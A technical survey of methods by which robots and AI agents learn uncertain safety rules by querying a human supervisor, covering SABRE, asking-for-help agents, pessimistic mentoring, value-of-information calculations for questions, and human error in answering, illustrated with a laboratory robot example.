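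A million candidates could still require 999,999 questions, but tolerating a few mistakes reduces this number sharply. *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (2016) cites an algorithm that, given *n* candidates, makes at most *k* mistakes and asks at most (*k* + 1)*n*^(1/(*k* + 1)) questions. For a million candidates, that is at most 2,000 questions if one mistake is allowed and 300 if two are.

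Suppose the learner is allowed one mistake and follows the majority of candidates whenever fewer than 1,000 disagree with it. If the majority is wrong, fewer than 1,000 candidates remain, and the learner can ask about every later disagreement. When at least 1,000 disagree, the learner asks immediately. Each answer removes at least 1,000 candidates, so this can happen at most 1,000 times. But the one mistake may be a violation, and if it instead wrongly blocks an allowed action, someone has to point it out.

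For some rules, asking is a very slow way to learn. Suppose entry depends on 40 conditions, each of which may have to be true, have to be false, or not matter. An enforcer that blocks whenever it is unsure, and is told about every wrongful block, learns the rule after at most 41 such blocks and commits no violations. Li and colleagues show that a learner that must ask whenever it is unsure may need on the order of a million (2²⁰) questions, because most of the answers could be "no", which shows only that at least one condition failed.

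### What the robot does while it waits

While the supervisor considers the question, the robot still has to do something, even if it only stands still. Waiting is harmless at the kitchen door, but it may not be in a moving vehicle. Wachi, Hashimoto and Hashimoto (2024), in *Long-Term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, criticise methods that assume every state has a safe action. For example, even a Formula 1 driver has no safe action in a car travelling at 100 km/h one metre from a brick wall.

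The enforcer therefore needs a fallback ready before it needs to ask. The conservative shield provides one, because the robot can follow it without breaking any candidate rule while waiting for the answer. If the supervisor never replies, the method amounts to conservative enforcement.

On the conveyor belt with two exits, the candidate rules disagree only at the junction, where the robot has no time to ask a question. The enforcer should therefore ask about one of the exits while the robot is still on the platform. Stepping onto the belt does not itself break any of the candidate rules, so an answer about that step would eliminate none of them.

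An answer can also arrive after the situation has changed. Suppose the robot asks to enter while empty-handed and unwashed, then picks up another chemical while it waits. A "yes" would leave only H3, which forbids entry while carrying a chemical. If the robot treated the answer as permission to enter now, it would break that rule. The enforcer should apply the answer to the run it asked about, update the candidate set, and then check the robot's current state.

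Wachi and colleagues replace the assumption that every state has a safe action with a weaker one. The designer supplies a cautious policy, such as driving at a low constant speed, that limits how far the state can change in one step. The agent uses this limit to estimate how dangerous later steps could become if it departs from the policy, and keeps the whole episode safe with high probability. But like Liaw and Plaut's algorithm, the method requires similar situations to carry similar risks.

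### SABRE: looking for disagreement

The limit of *n* − 1 questions does not bound the time the robot takes to ask them. If the robot never goes to the kitchen door after a pick-up, it never asks, and it may miss useful work that the supervisor would have permitted. If there are infinitely many candidates, such as one for every possible minimum distance from a person, there is no such limit.

*Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) addresses both problems with an algorithm called SABRE. The agent acts in episodes of *H* steps and earns a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. Between episodes it can ask a human whether particular actions were safe in states it has already visited. It never waits for an answer during an episode, because it follows a known safe policy wherever it is unsure. For a cleaning robot, that policy could be to stay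 still, end the episode or let an expert take over.

The labels are only "safe" or "unsafe". People find these easier to give than numerical scores, but they give less information. If two metres from a person is safe and half a metre is unsafe, the limit could be anywhere in between. Numerical scores at a few distances could show the trend, and so roughly where the limit lies.

SABRE uses three sets, all of which depend on the labels so far, *D*:

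- The *candidate set* V(*D*) contains every safety function *f* that agrees with the labels. For a state *s* and an action *a*, *f*(*s*, *a*) is +1 if the action is safe and −1 if it is not.
- The *region of disagreement* for an action *a* contains every state *s* where two functions in V(*D*) give different values of *f*(*s*, *a*).
- The *surely safe policies* Π(*D*) are those that are safe under every function in V(*D*), together with the known safe policy.

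A robot can be safe in the region where the candidate rules disagree. For example, a washed robot can stand at the kitchen door without danger while they disagree about whether it may enter.

Let *U* be the highest probability, across all truly safe policies, of reaching a disagreement during an episode. Bennett and colleagues prove that restricting the agent to surely safe policies lowers its expected reward per episode by at most *H* × *U*. This holds because the best truly safe policy can be made surely safe by switching to the known safe policy wherever there is disagreement. The modified policy differs from the original only in episodes that reach a disagreement, and each of those can lose at most *H*. With *H* = 20 steps and *U* = 0.01, the loss is at most 0.2.

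Trying to reduce *U* by letting the agent pursue its reward and ask about any disagreement it meets gives no good bound, for two reasons. First, the reward may not lead the agent to the disagreements that matter. For example, a laboratory robot restricted to surely safe behaviour earns nothing at the kitchen door after a pick-up, so it has no reason to go there and discover that it needs to ask. Second, the standard results on how quickly labels shrink a region of disagreement assume that cases come from a fixed distribution, but the agent's behaviour changes as it learns.

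SABRE instead rewards the agent for finding disagreement:

1. At the start of each epoch, it computes the surely safe policies and keeps this set fixed for the whole epoch.
2. It gives the agent a temporary reward of 1 for every visit to a state where the safety of some action is in doubt. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm looks for the surely safe policy that collects the most of this reward.
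3. The agent runs that policy for a batch of episodes, and the human labels every doubtful action in the states it visited.
4. After repeating steps 2 and 3 several times, SABRE starts a new epoch with the larger set of surely safe policies.
5. After the last epoch, the agent trains on its real reward, using only surely safe policies.

Several epochs are necessary because the robot can't reach some disagreements until it has resolved others. If the kitchen leads to a storeroom whose rule is also uncertain, the robot can reach the storeroom only after learning that it may enter the kitchen. The proof uses *H* epochs because the labels from each epoch settle one more step of every safe policy.

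### Assumptions and bounds

SABRE never takes an unsafe action, during training or afterwards, if the true safety function is in the class and the known safe policy really is safe. That guarantee holds with certainty. Three further assumptions limit how long learning takes:

- The reinforcement-learning algorithm can nearly maximise any reward while using only the policies it is given.
- A limited number of safe policies, *d*_Π, together cover the states that any safe policy visits. In a finite environment, this number is at most the number of states.
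- The region of disagreement shrinks in proportion as the candidates get closer to the truth. The *disagreement coefficient*, which is at most *d*_θ, measures how large the region can be relative to the candidates' distance from the truth.

Let *d*_VC be the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension of the class of safety functions, a measure of its complexity that is at most log₂ *n* for *n* functions. With probability at least 1 − δ, the final policy's expected reward is within ε of the best safe policy's. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the bound on the number of episodes is

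*H*⁴ ε⁻¹ log(1/δ) *d*_Π *d*_θ² *d*_VC + *H* *d*_Π *n*_Alg,

where *n*_Alg is the number of episodes that the learning algorithm needs for one reward, at accuracy ε/*H*². With *A* available actions, the bound on the number of labels, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ, is

*A* log(1/ε) log(1/δ) *H*² *d*_Π *d*_θ² *d*_VC.

Halving ε at least doubles the bound on episodes but adds only a fixed amount to the bound on labels, so most of the extra episodes don't need a human to label anything.

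Both bounds can be very loose. In the published version, for a finite environment and a standard learning algorithm, the bound on episodes grows as *H*⁸, where *H* is the length of an episode, so doubling the length multiplies the bound by 256. The disagreement coefficient can also be large. Suppose each of *n* candidates forbids a different one of *n* doors, and the robot reaches each door equally often. Any two candidates disagree at only two doors, but the whole set disagrees at all of them, which makes the coefficient *n*/2. With a finite list like this, an enforcer that updates the candidate set after every label needs at most *n* − 1 labels, whatever the coefficient is.

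Bennett and colleagues tested SABRE in a simulation with four actions and episodes of five steps. The agent could take a path that gave high reward but on which it learned about safety slowly, or one that gave low reward but on which it learned quickly. SABRE learned about safety for 5,500 episodes, learned to earn reward for 1,000 and used the final policy for 500. It ended with nearly the best possible reward, took no unsafe actions and needed labels for about 0.2% of the state-action pairs it encountered. An ordinary learning algorithm earned a similar final reward but took many unsafe actions while learning.

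The obvious method also did very well when the researchers restricted it to actions known to be safe. SABRE learned the safety function in fewer rounds of labelling and reached a good policy sooner, in an environment the researchers had designed to require deliberate exploration. They describe the obvious method as potentially strong and leave open whether it has a similar guarantee. SABRE's proof is therefore stronger support for it than this experiment is.

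### Rules that depend on history

SABRE's safety functions depend only on the current state and action, but they can represent H1, H2 and H3 if they use the product's state, which records the relevant history. In the combined state ACC, for example, H1 gives "enter" the value −1, and H2 and H3 give it +1. Bennett and colleagues use a smaller version of this method when they add the time step to the state.

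In the laboratory, the combined monitor has only five reachable states while no candidate is broken, so *d*_Π is at most 5. With twenty unrelated automata, *d*_Π could be in the billions, and the bounds would be useless. If the environment has dead ends, such as the conveyor belt, the designer should also limit the surely safe policies to what the conservative shield allows.

The human also needs the history, because a photograph of the robot at the kitchen door does not show whether it has washed. The question therefore has to include a recording or summary of the run. SABRE can query the human only about states the robot has reached, so the robot must first pick up a chemical, put it down, wash and go to the door. It can do this without breaking any of the three rules.

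### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

Some agents have no list of candidate rules. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that can ask a mentor what to do but never learns how dangerous an action was. A catastrophe here is any irreparable harm. The agent should ask less and less often while its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's.

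The agent decides when to ask by comparing its situation with earlier ones. Let μ(*s*, *a*) be the probability of avoiding catastrophe at this step after taking action *a* in situation *s*, and let π(*s*) be the mentor's choice there. The *local generalization* assumption is that, for any two situations *s* and *s′*,

|μ(*s*, π(*s*)) − μ(*s*, π(*s′*))| ≤ *L* × the distance between *s* and *s′*,

where *L* is a constant that the agent does not need to know. If the agent copies what the mentor did in a similar situation, its risk differs little from the mentor's. For example, advice about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray should also suit a 3.1 mm spot if everything else is similar.

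This assumption is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that any agent that asks about a vanishing share of its situations can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. They divide the possible situations into many small sections and choose the right action separately for each. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million steps and *L* = 1. An agent that asks almost no questions guesses wrong about half the time. Each wrong guess has an average risk of 1 in 40,000, so the chance of avoiding catastrophe through half a million of them is about e^(−12.5), or four in a million.

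The guarantee therefore also requires the mentor's policy to come from a known class of limited complexity. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, a later paper from the same group, gives a version of the algorithm with these steps:

1. The agent keeps a weight for each policy that the mentor might be following and uses the weights to propose an action.
2. It looks for an earlier situation where it asked and the mentor took that same action. If the nearest one is more than ε away, it asks again, copies the mentor and stores the answer.
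3. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.
4. At random steps, familiar or not, it also asks in order to correct the weights.

The weights keep the number of wrong actions low, and the distance check limits the extra risk of each wrong action to *L*ε. If *n* numbers describe a situation and the agent acts for *T* steps, the total extra risk is proportional to *T*^(−1/(2*n* + 2)), apart from a logarithmic factor. The number of questions is proportional to *T*^((2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2)). The constants depend on the complexity of the policy class and on how widely the situations vary.

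Ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent would ask about 32,000 questions in a million steps when *n* = 1, and more than 500,000 when *n* = 10. The paper describes its rates as barely sublinear when *n* is large, and suggests that starting from a set of recorded examples could improve them.

*Safe Learning* also extends the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward in environments where mistakes can be permanent. It compares an agent and a mentor that start in the same place and then act independently. Some earlier work measured only how well the agent did from wherever it ended up, so an agent that had done permanent damage could still score perfectly. Under the stricter comparison, the agent's total shortfall still grows more slowly than *T*. A catastrophe can reduce total reward by at most *T*, and the risk of one shrinks as *T* grows.

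Local generalization is a strong assumption for rules about history. If the laboratory robot describes its situation only by its position and its gripper, its description at the kitchen door is the same whether or not it has washed. The distance between the two situations is then zero, and the mentor's choice to enter in one could be harmful in the other. Adding "washed since the last pick-up" to the description solves this, but the designer has to know that washing matters. If the description distinguishes all five combined states and the robot treats each as unfamiliar, it asks at least once in each, whereas a robot with a list of three candidate rules needs at most two questions.

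### The pessimistic agent and its mentor

The agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* plans for the worst of the most probable world models, which together cover a share β of its posterior. Because this makes it reluctant to try anything new, it can hand a decision to a mentor. At each step it compares two values, both between 0 and 1:

- *Y* is the highest value that the agent can guarantee under all the models in the set.
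- *X* is the value of following the mentor, according to one model of the world and one model of the mentor, both drawn at random from the posterior.

The agent defers if *X* exceeds *Y* by more than a random positive amount. For example, if that amount is uniform between 0 and 2, *X* = 0.9 and *Y* = 0.3 give a 30% chance of deferring. The agent also always defers if *Y* is zero, because every plan could then be worthless under some model in the set.

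*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns* proves that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that its probability of deferring approaches zero. It gives no limit on how many times the agent defers before then. The proofs assume that the true world and the mentor's true policy are among the models, and that real rewards stay above some positive minimum.

The safety theorem concerns events that have never happened. For any event *E* that is simple enough to compute, the probability that the agent never causes *E* for the first time is at least 1 − (1 − β)/*w*, where *w* is the prior probability of a model that matches the real world until *E* happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Until *E* happens, no observation can distinguish this model from the truth, so their relative probabilities stay fixed. If β is high enough, the model remains in the set and makes any plan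 that causes *E* look worthless. The agent then either chooses another plan or defers.

The theorem's main attraction is that nobody has to define *E* in advance. In the laboratory, *E* could be "entering with an unwashed chemical", even if no one had thought to write that rule down. But the required pessimism can be extreme. If *w* is 0.0001, a 95% guarantee requires β to be at least 0.999995, and at β = 0.95 the theorem guarantees nothing. According to the paper, computing the posterior is also intractable except for very simple classes of models.

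### What each method leaves unprotected

The methods ask for different kinds of help and fail in different ways:

| | SABRE | Asking when unfamiliar | Pessimistic agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the human provides | Labels for particular actions | The action the mentor would take | An action taken on the agent's behalf |
| Main assumptions | True rule in the class; known safe policy; episodes that restart | Similar situations carry similar risks; exact distances; mentor's policy in a known class | True world and mentor among the models; exact posterior |
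| Possible effect of one wrong answer | Eliminates the true rule | Spreads to similar situations | Sets a harmful precedent |

SABRE is the most vulnerable to hypotheses that confidently agree on a wrong answer. For example, the supervisor may have H4 in mind while H1, H2 and H3 all permit an unwashed pick-up after a visit to the kitchen. The enforcer never asks when the hypotheses agree, so the robot goes ahead. Li and colleagues note that their limit on the number of questions still holds when the true hypothesis is missing, but the learner's answers may then be wrong.

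The other two methods could catch this case. If the robot's description of its situation includes the kitchen visit, the distance check flags the first pick-up afterwards as unfamiliar, and the robot asks. If the description omits the visit, the check detects nothing new. A sufficiently pessimistic agent whose mentor always washes first would probably never skip the wash, but after the mentor has skipped it once, the theorem no longer rules out the agent doing the same.

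Demonstrations also provide narrower information than labels do. A mentor standing in for a washed robot that is carrying a chemical might put the chemical on the shelf before entering. That action is safe under all three rules, but it doesn't show whether the robot could safely have entered with the chemical. But people may be better at avoiding danger than at recognising it. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns* points out that a mentor may not recognise that a sequence of actions leads to disaster, even if they would never carry it out.

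An enforcer could combine the approaches by acting without asking only when every candidate rule permits the action and the situation resembles earlier ones. This would protect against some missing rules, but the enforcer would also ask about harmless changes, such as a newly painted kitchen door. It would also need a reliable test for unfamiliar situations, which *Safe Learning* calls a major open problem.

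## Choosing a question and judging whether it is worth asking

An enforcer that asks the supervisor whenever the candidate rules disagree will interrupt over a candidate with a probability of one in a million as readily as over one with a probability of a half. It also asks about whatever the robot is doing at the time, even if another question would resolve more of the uncertainty. A disagreement means that an answer could eliminate a candidate, but whether the answer justifies the interruption depends on what the robot would do without it.

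### What one answer is worth

Suppose the robot is at the kitchen door, empty-handed and washed. H1 forbids entry and has a probability of 0.2, while H2 and H3 permit it. Contaminating the kitchen costs 100, a detour that avoids the kitchen costs 5, and a question costs 1, all in the same unit. The supervisor always answers correctly. The robot's three options have these average costs:

- Entering costs 0.2 × 100 = 20.
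- Taking the detour costs 5.
- Asking and then following the answer costs 1 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 0 = 2.

Without an answer, the robot would take the detour and incur a penalty of 5. With an answer, its average penalty would be 1, not counting any penalty for asking. The answer is therefore worth 4, and asking is worthwhile if it adds a penalty of less than 4.

Raiffa and Schlaifer set out this calculation in 1961 as part of statistical decision theory. *Value of Information* (2026) applies it to AI agents that talk to users. At each turn, the agent takes the expected utility after an answer and subtracts the utility of acting now and a penalty for asking. It asks the best question only if the result is positive. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) proposes that people's own clarification questions follow an equivalent quantity, *expected regret*, which is how much worse, on average, their best uninformed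 choice is than the choice they would make with full information. In the laboratory example, the detour is unnecessary with probability 0.8 and then wastes 5, so the expected regret is again 4.

If H1 had a probability of 1%, entering would cost 1 and asking would cost 1.05, so the robot should enter. With these costs, asking is the best option when the probability of harm is between about 1.1% and 80%. The answer is worth most, 4.75, at a probability of 5%, where entering and taking the detour cost the same. It is worth only 2.5 at 50%, where it is hardest to predict, so the most valuable question is not always the one with the least predictable answer.

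A conservative enforcer would ask even at 0.01, because its only alternative is the detour and the answer saves 4.95 on average. The lower threshold also depends heavily on the figure for harm, which somebody has to choose. Raising the figure for contamination from 100 to 1,000 would lower the threshold from 1.1% to 0.1%.

### Answers that the robot can use again

The answer "safe" rules out H1 for every later task and leaves H2 and H3 with probabilities of 0.625 and 0.375. A calculation for a single visit ignores this benefit. If the robot will make the same entry ten times and H1 has a probability of 0.2, ten detours cost 50, while asking once has an expected cost of 1 + 0.2 × 50 = 11. The answer is therefore worth 40 before subtracting the cost of 1 for asking.

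Reuse can also reverse the decision at a probability of 0.01, depending on what happens after a forbidden entry. Suppose the robot will enter *n* times:

- If every forbidden entry does the same harm and nobody notices, entering without asking costs *n* on average, and asking costs 1 + 0.05*n*. Asking is cheaper from two visits onwards.
- If only the first forbidden entry does any harm, entering costs 1 in total, and asking never pays.
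- If the supervisor reports the first forbidden entry, the robot learns the rule by entering. This costs 1 + 0.05(*n* − 1), which is always 0.05 less than asking.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) includes the third possibility in its method, which compares asking first with acting and being corrected afterwards.

An answer about one kind of entry is also evidence about the others. Suppose the robot will face each of the three disputed kinds of entry once and can always take a detour instead, at a penalty of 5. Without any answers, it takes three detours, for a total penalty of 15. The table compares the possible first questions. The last two columns give the average number of questions needed for two purposes if the robot starts with that question.

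| Is it safe to enter ... | Probability of "yes" | Value of the answer | Questions to identify the rule | Questions to find one safe way in, or show there is none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty-handed and washed? | 0.8 | 4 | 1.8 | 1 |
| Carrying and washed? | 0.5 | 5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Empty-handed and unwashed? | 0.3 | 3 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

For a robot with this mixture of tasks, the best question is whether it may enter while carrying the chemical, even if it is now standing at the door with empty hands. But if it only needs some permitted way into the kitchen and can wash and put the chemical down, it should ask whether it may enter empty-handed and washed. A "yes" gives it a safe way in, and a "no" leaves only H1, which rules out every way in.

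Once the robot has that "yes", it may have no reason to find out whether H2 or H3 is the true rule. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) states that an answer has no positive value as information if it changes neither the agent's beliefs, nor what it has authority to do, nor the value of its later actions. A robot that always washes and puts things down would behave identically under H2 and H3, so it should not ask which one is true.

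### Asking until one plan is safe

*Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) studies how a robot can find one safe plan with as few questions as possible. The world is described by features, such as whether a carpet is clean or a door is shut. The robot knows that it may change some features, called free, and must never change others, called locked. The remaining features are unknown, and the robot has a probability that each one is free. It can ask about one unknown feature at a time, and must treat each as locked until it has permission to change it. The plan must also reach the robot's goal, so standing still does not count as a safe plan.

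The robot stops asking when it has a plan that changes only free features, or when every plan would change a locked one. In the second case it tells the human that it cannot do the task safely. To decide what to ask, it first lists the plans that would be best under some combination of answers. It can ignore any feature that none of these plans changes.

In one example, a robot can reach a switch by two routes. Both routes change feature 1. The upper route also changes feature 2, and the lower route changes feature 3. Each way of stopping is a *set-cover problem*, in which the answers must include at least one member of every set on a list:

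- To prove that no safe plan exists, the locked features must include a member of {1, 2} and a member of {1, 3}, the features that each route changes. Feature 1 is enough by itself, and so are features 2 and 3 together.
- To show that a safe plan exists, the free features must include a member of {1} and a member of {2, 3}. These are the smallest groups of features that would block both routes if they were all locked.

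Suppose feature 1 is free with probability 0.5 and the other two with probability 0.6 each. The robot needs fewer questions on average if it starts with feature 1. Half the time feature 1 is locked and the robot can stop. Otherwise it asks about feature 2, and about feature 3 only if feature 2 is locked. This takes 1 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.4) = 1.7 questions on average. If the robot instead picks the route most likely to be safe and asks first about that route's feature most likely to be free, it starts with feature 2 or 3 and needs 2.24 questions on average.

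Finding the best order is impractical when many features are relevant, so Zhang and colleagues score each question by estimating how much of both lists it will cover. Feature 1 has a 0.5 probability of being free, which would cover one of the two sets on the second list, and the same probability of being locked, which would cover both sets on the first. Its score is 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 2/2 = 0.75. Features 2 and 3 each score 0.5.

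The score can be misleading when one outcome is much more likely than the other. If feature 1 is free with probability 0.9 and the others with probability 0.1, there is probably no safe route. Asking about features 2 and 3 first is the quickest way to prove this, taking 2.09 questions on average. But the score ranks feature 1 first, and starting there takes 2.71 questions on average. A second score avoids this mistake by accounting for how likely each outcome is.

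The researchers tested both scores in a simulation where a robot had to cross a 6 × 6 grid to turn off a switch. The grid had 10 to 14 randomly placed carpets, and the robot did not know which ones it was allowed to dirty. Over 200 random layouts per setting, choosing questions by either score took close to the minimum number of questions. The second score came closer but took slightly more computation. With 14 carpets, finding the exact best question took about 41 seconds, far longer than computing either score. Simpler methods that aimed at only one of the two outcomes did well only when that outcome was likely. The pattern was similar on a 10 × 10 grid with 40 carpets.

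Zhang and colleagues assume that an answer about one feature gives no information about the others. This does not hold for H1, H2 and H3, because every answer about one kind of entry changes the probabilities of the other kinds. Their stopping test still applies, so the robot can stop asking when every remaining candidate permits the same plan, or when they all forbid every plan that would complete the task.

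### One question to improve a safe plan

In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018), the robot already has a safe plan that does the task, but the plan may be slow. The robot can ask the human one question, about at most *k* features, to look for a better plan. It has no probabilities for the answers.

A question's regret is how much more valuable the plan made available by a different question would have been. For each possible question, the robot finds the combination of free features that makes this regret largest. It then asks the question whose largest regret is smallest.

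Suppose the robot in the laboratory may ask about one kind of entry. The detour costs 5, entering after both washing and putting the chemical down costs 2, and entering after only one of the two costs 1. If the robot asks about doing both, its largest regret is 1, because under H2 or H3 another question would have let it enter at a cost of 1 instead of 2. If it asks about washing alone and H3 is true, the answer is "no" and it takes the detour at a cost of 5. Another question would have let it enter at a cost of 1, so its regret is 4. Asking about putting the chemical down alone has the same largest regret, so the minimax choice is to ask about doing both.

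Averaging over the posterior leads to the same choice here, but it can lead to a different one. If H2 had a probability of 0.9 and the others 0.05 each, asking only about washing would have an average cost of 1.4, compared with 2.15 for asking about both. The minimax robot would still ask about both, because its choice does not depend on the probabilities.

The 2018 algorithm finds the minimax question without checking every combination of features. In 1,500 simulated layouts with ten carpets, its questions had the same largest regret as those found by exhaustive search. A greedy method built up the question plan by plan, each time adding every unknown feature that the plan would change. It was nearly as good for small questions, but did worse when the robot had many relevant features and could ask about several. Using an approximate method to choose the question can make the question less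 useful, but it cannot make the robot unsafe, because the robot still changes only what the human has explicitly permitted.

### Choosing a run for the teacher to judge

When the uncertainty is about an LTL formula, the natural question is whether a particular run is acceptable. In their work on interactive training, Shah and colleagues choose the run for which the total probability of the formulas that accept it is closest to 0.5. The robot performs that run and the teacher labels it.

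To produce the run, the method selects the final state of the combined monitor with the most uncertain verdict. It then trains the robot with a temporary reward of 1 for reaching that state and a penalty for making it unreachable. In a table-setting example, two formulas require the bowl and forbid the fork, but one of them, which has a probability of 0.3, also requires the plate to go down before the bowl. The robot places only the bowl, because placing the plate first would satisfy both formulas.

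In simulation, three learners started from the same two demonstrations and received between one and six further runs. One chose its own queries, another performed random actions and asked about those, and the third received more demonstrations. Across 200 random rules for each number of runs, the learner that chose its queries formed the beliefs closest to the true rule, and its lead grew with more runs. The third learner became about equally confident but was less accurate. The researchers suggest that repeated, identical demonstrations led it to favour overly strict rules.

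Twenty-seven people also taught a real robot to set a table, each giving two demonstrations and answering three queries. The robot made no mistakes in the three test runs that followed each session. The median similarity between its beliefs and the true rule was 0.83, and its most probable formula was exactly right for 16 of the 27. All participants used the active method, so this study does not show how much the choice of queries contributed.

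A robot that sets a table can safely perform a run that has a 50% chance of being wrong. In the laboratory, the run with exactly that chance is carrying a washed chemical into the kitchen, so the robot should describe or simulate it instead. Choosing the run closest to 50% also ignores the consequences of a mistake. This criterion is suited to identifying the rule, but a robot using it would skip a question about a 5% risk even where that answer is worth the most.

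*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) handles much larger sets of candidates. Its program keeps every formula up to a given size that fits the labels so far. It takes one as its current guess, picks a rival, and searches for a run on which the two disagree. Whatever label the teacher gives, the program removes at least one of the two formulas from the set. If no such run exists, the formulas mean the same thing and the program discards the rival without asking. It can also limit the search to runs that are possible in a particular environment, so it would never ask about washing in a laboratory without a sink.

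The number of questions is at most one less than the number of formulas with different meanings, which is also the limit when the learner asks at every disagreement. In practice it was far lower. The learner identified all 36 target rules when it compared its guess with every rival, in sets of up to 5.1 million formulas. After ten initial labels, it needed an average of 6.2 more labels for unrestricted runs and 2.5 more in the simulated environments. The teacher was a program that never made mistakes, and the learner knew the size of the true formula to within one symbol.

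### When the answer may be wrong

An unreliable answer is worth less, and above a certain error rate it is worth nothing. Suppose the robot is empty-handed and washed, H1 again has a probability of 0.2, and the supervisor gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, whichever rule is true. If the robot asks and obeys, its average cost is 2 + 23*e*. At an error rate of 5% this is 3.15, compared with 5 for the detour. Above about 13%, asking has a higher average cost than the detour.

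If the error rate is above about 17%, the answer would be useless even if asking carried no penalty. At an error rate of 20%, for example, the answer "safe" lowers the probability of H1 only to about 0.06. Entering would still have an expected loss of 5.9, so the robot would take the detour whatever the supervisor said.

Two answers may be useful even when one is not. If the robot asks again after a first "safe" and the supervisor's errors are independent, a second "safe" lowers the probability of H1 to about 0.015. This plan's total loss, including the loss from asking the questions, is 4.88, slightly less than the detour's. A method that looks only one question ahead would miss this plan. But the second answer helps only if the errors are independent, and a supervisor who has misunderstood the question will probably repeat the error.

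Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, put such numbers into a cost model for a robot arm that has failed at a task. The robot can act on its own diagnosis, which is right with probability *p*, or ask a human first. A correct repair costs 1, a wrong one costs 11 including the correct repair afterwards, and a question costs 3. The human's answer is right 80% of the time, unhelpful 15% of the time and wrong 5% of the time. After an unhelpful answer, the robot falls back on its own diagnosis. The average costs are

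- acting: *p* + 11(1 − *p*) = 11 − 10*p*
- asking: 3 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.15 × (11 − 10*p*) + 0.05 × 11 = 6 − 1.5*p*

Asking and acting cost the same when the robot's probability of being right is *p* ≈ 0.588. A robot that is right 40% of the time should ask, because asking costs 5.4 and acting costs 7. One that is right 80% of the time should act, because acting costs 3 and asking costs 4.8. The threshold rises to 0.82 if the question itself costs 1 and falls to 0.24 if it costs 6. If it costs 10, the robot should never ask.

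The threshold's usefulness depends on how accurately *p* is estimated. Pathak and Krishna measured *p* on separate test cases, because the stated confidence of the AI models they studied did not indicate whether a diagnosis was right. They also considered a third option, consulting another sensor. A simple classifier identified the cause of a failed grasp 99% of the time from force measurements, while none of their image classifiers exceeded 55%. For some failures, then, the robot already has a sensor that provides better evidence than the one it is using. The laboratory robot doesn't have this option, because no sensor measures which rule the supervisor has in mind.

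An enforcer can misinterpret even a correct answer. When the simulated human named the cause in the same words as the robot's list of options, two of the models chose correctly about 78% of the time after asking. When the human described the same causes in everyday language, such as saying that an object kept sliding out of the fingers, their accuracy fell to about 50%. The accuracy of two other models barely changed. An enforcer should therefore include its own misreadings in the error rate.

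### When several robots need the same person

A supervisor who is answering one robot cannot answer another, and the fixed penalty per question used so far does not account for this. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models one person who oversees several AI agents, each of which lacks a piece of information. In each period, an agent can search its records, do work that does not need the missing information, or submit a question. The person is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. Searches, questions, answers and delays all carry penalties.

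Wang and colleagues prove that having other work to do can make it best for an agent to ask sooner, because it can work while it waits. In one of their examples, adding a single unit of work raises the probability that the person has to answer from 0.5 to 0.75. Letting agents keep searching after they ask, and withdraw the question if they find the answer, can also increase the number of questions the person answers while lowering the total cost. A small number of questions therefore does not by itself show that agents are using a person's time well.

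Which task the person should answer first depends on what other tasks are waiting. Suppose task A is urgent but has a 75% chance of being answered by a search of the records, and task B is less urgent and has a 10% chance. With only these two, the person should answer A first. Now add task C, which only the person can answer. If the person answers A first, B and C will probably both have to wait. It is better to answer B during the search for A's answer, since that search will probably succeed and leave the person free for C. No priority score calculated for each task separately can give the right order in both cases.

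Calculating the best order exactly becomes impractical with many tasks, so Wang and colleagues instead add up the extra loss that each pair of tasks incurs by sharing one person rather than having one each. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, this method came within 0.07% of the lowest possible loss on average. Its loss was 18% to 31% lower than that of three simple rules for when to ask. In a small test with real AI agents, its advantage over a version that ignored competition for the person's time was clear only when the person was rarely available and searching added heavily to the loss. The model assumes that answers are always correct and that agents never act on a guess, so it leaves out the risk that makes safety questions necessary.

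The same reasoning changes the calculation at the kitchen door. Suppose the robot's question would keep another robot waiting for two periods, adding a penalty of 2 per period. The total penalty for asking is then 5 instead of 1. The answer is worth only 4, so the robot should take the detour.

Fewer and better-timed requests can also make supervision easier. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, trained a robot to ask for help when it was unlikely to make progress alone and past interventions suggested that help would work. Twenty people supervised a four-legged robot exploring an outdoor area while they also checked the objects it had detected. The robot sent 10.7 alerts per ten-minute session with the learned policy, compared with 17.0 under a rule that alerted the supervisor whenever the robot was stuck or slow. It also explored 678 square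 metres instead of 596, and participants reported a lower workload. The method needs a quick measure of whether help was useful, and the area explored provides one. An enforcer rarely has such a measure for a safety rule, because nobody observes the violation that a supervisor prevented.

### Questions that people can answer

The error rate depends on the question as well as on the person. The most direct approach would be to show the supervisor a formula and ask whether it is the intended rule. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 people whether a formula in signal temporal logic guaranteed that a team of robots would win a game of capture the flag. Participants chose from three possible answers and were right 45% of the time on average.

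Participants also tended to approve the rules they were shown. They were right more often than not when a rule guaranteed a win, but usually wrong when it allowed a losing plan. For a safety rule, wrongly approving it is the more dangerous mistake. People who knew formal methods scored somewhat better but were often overconfident. Rewriting the formula in English or as a decision tree made no significant difference. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), a study of misconceptions about LTL, points out that there is no safeguard against misunderstanding a formula, because the software will enforce it exactly as written.

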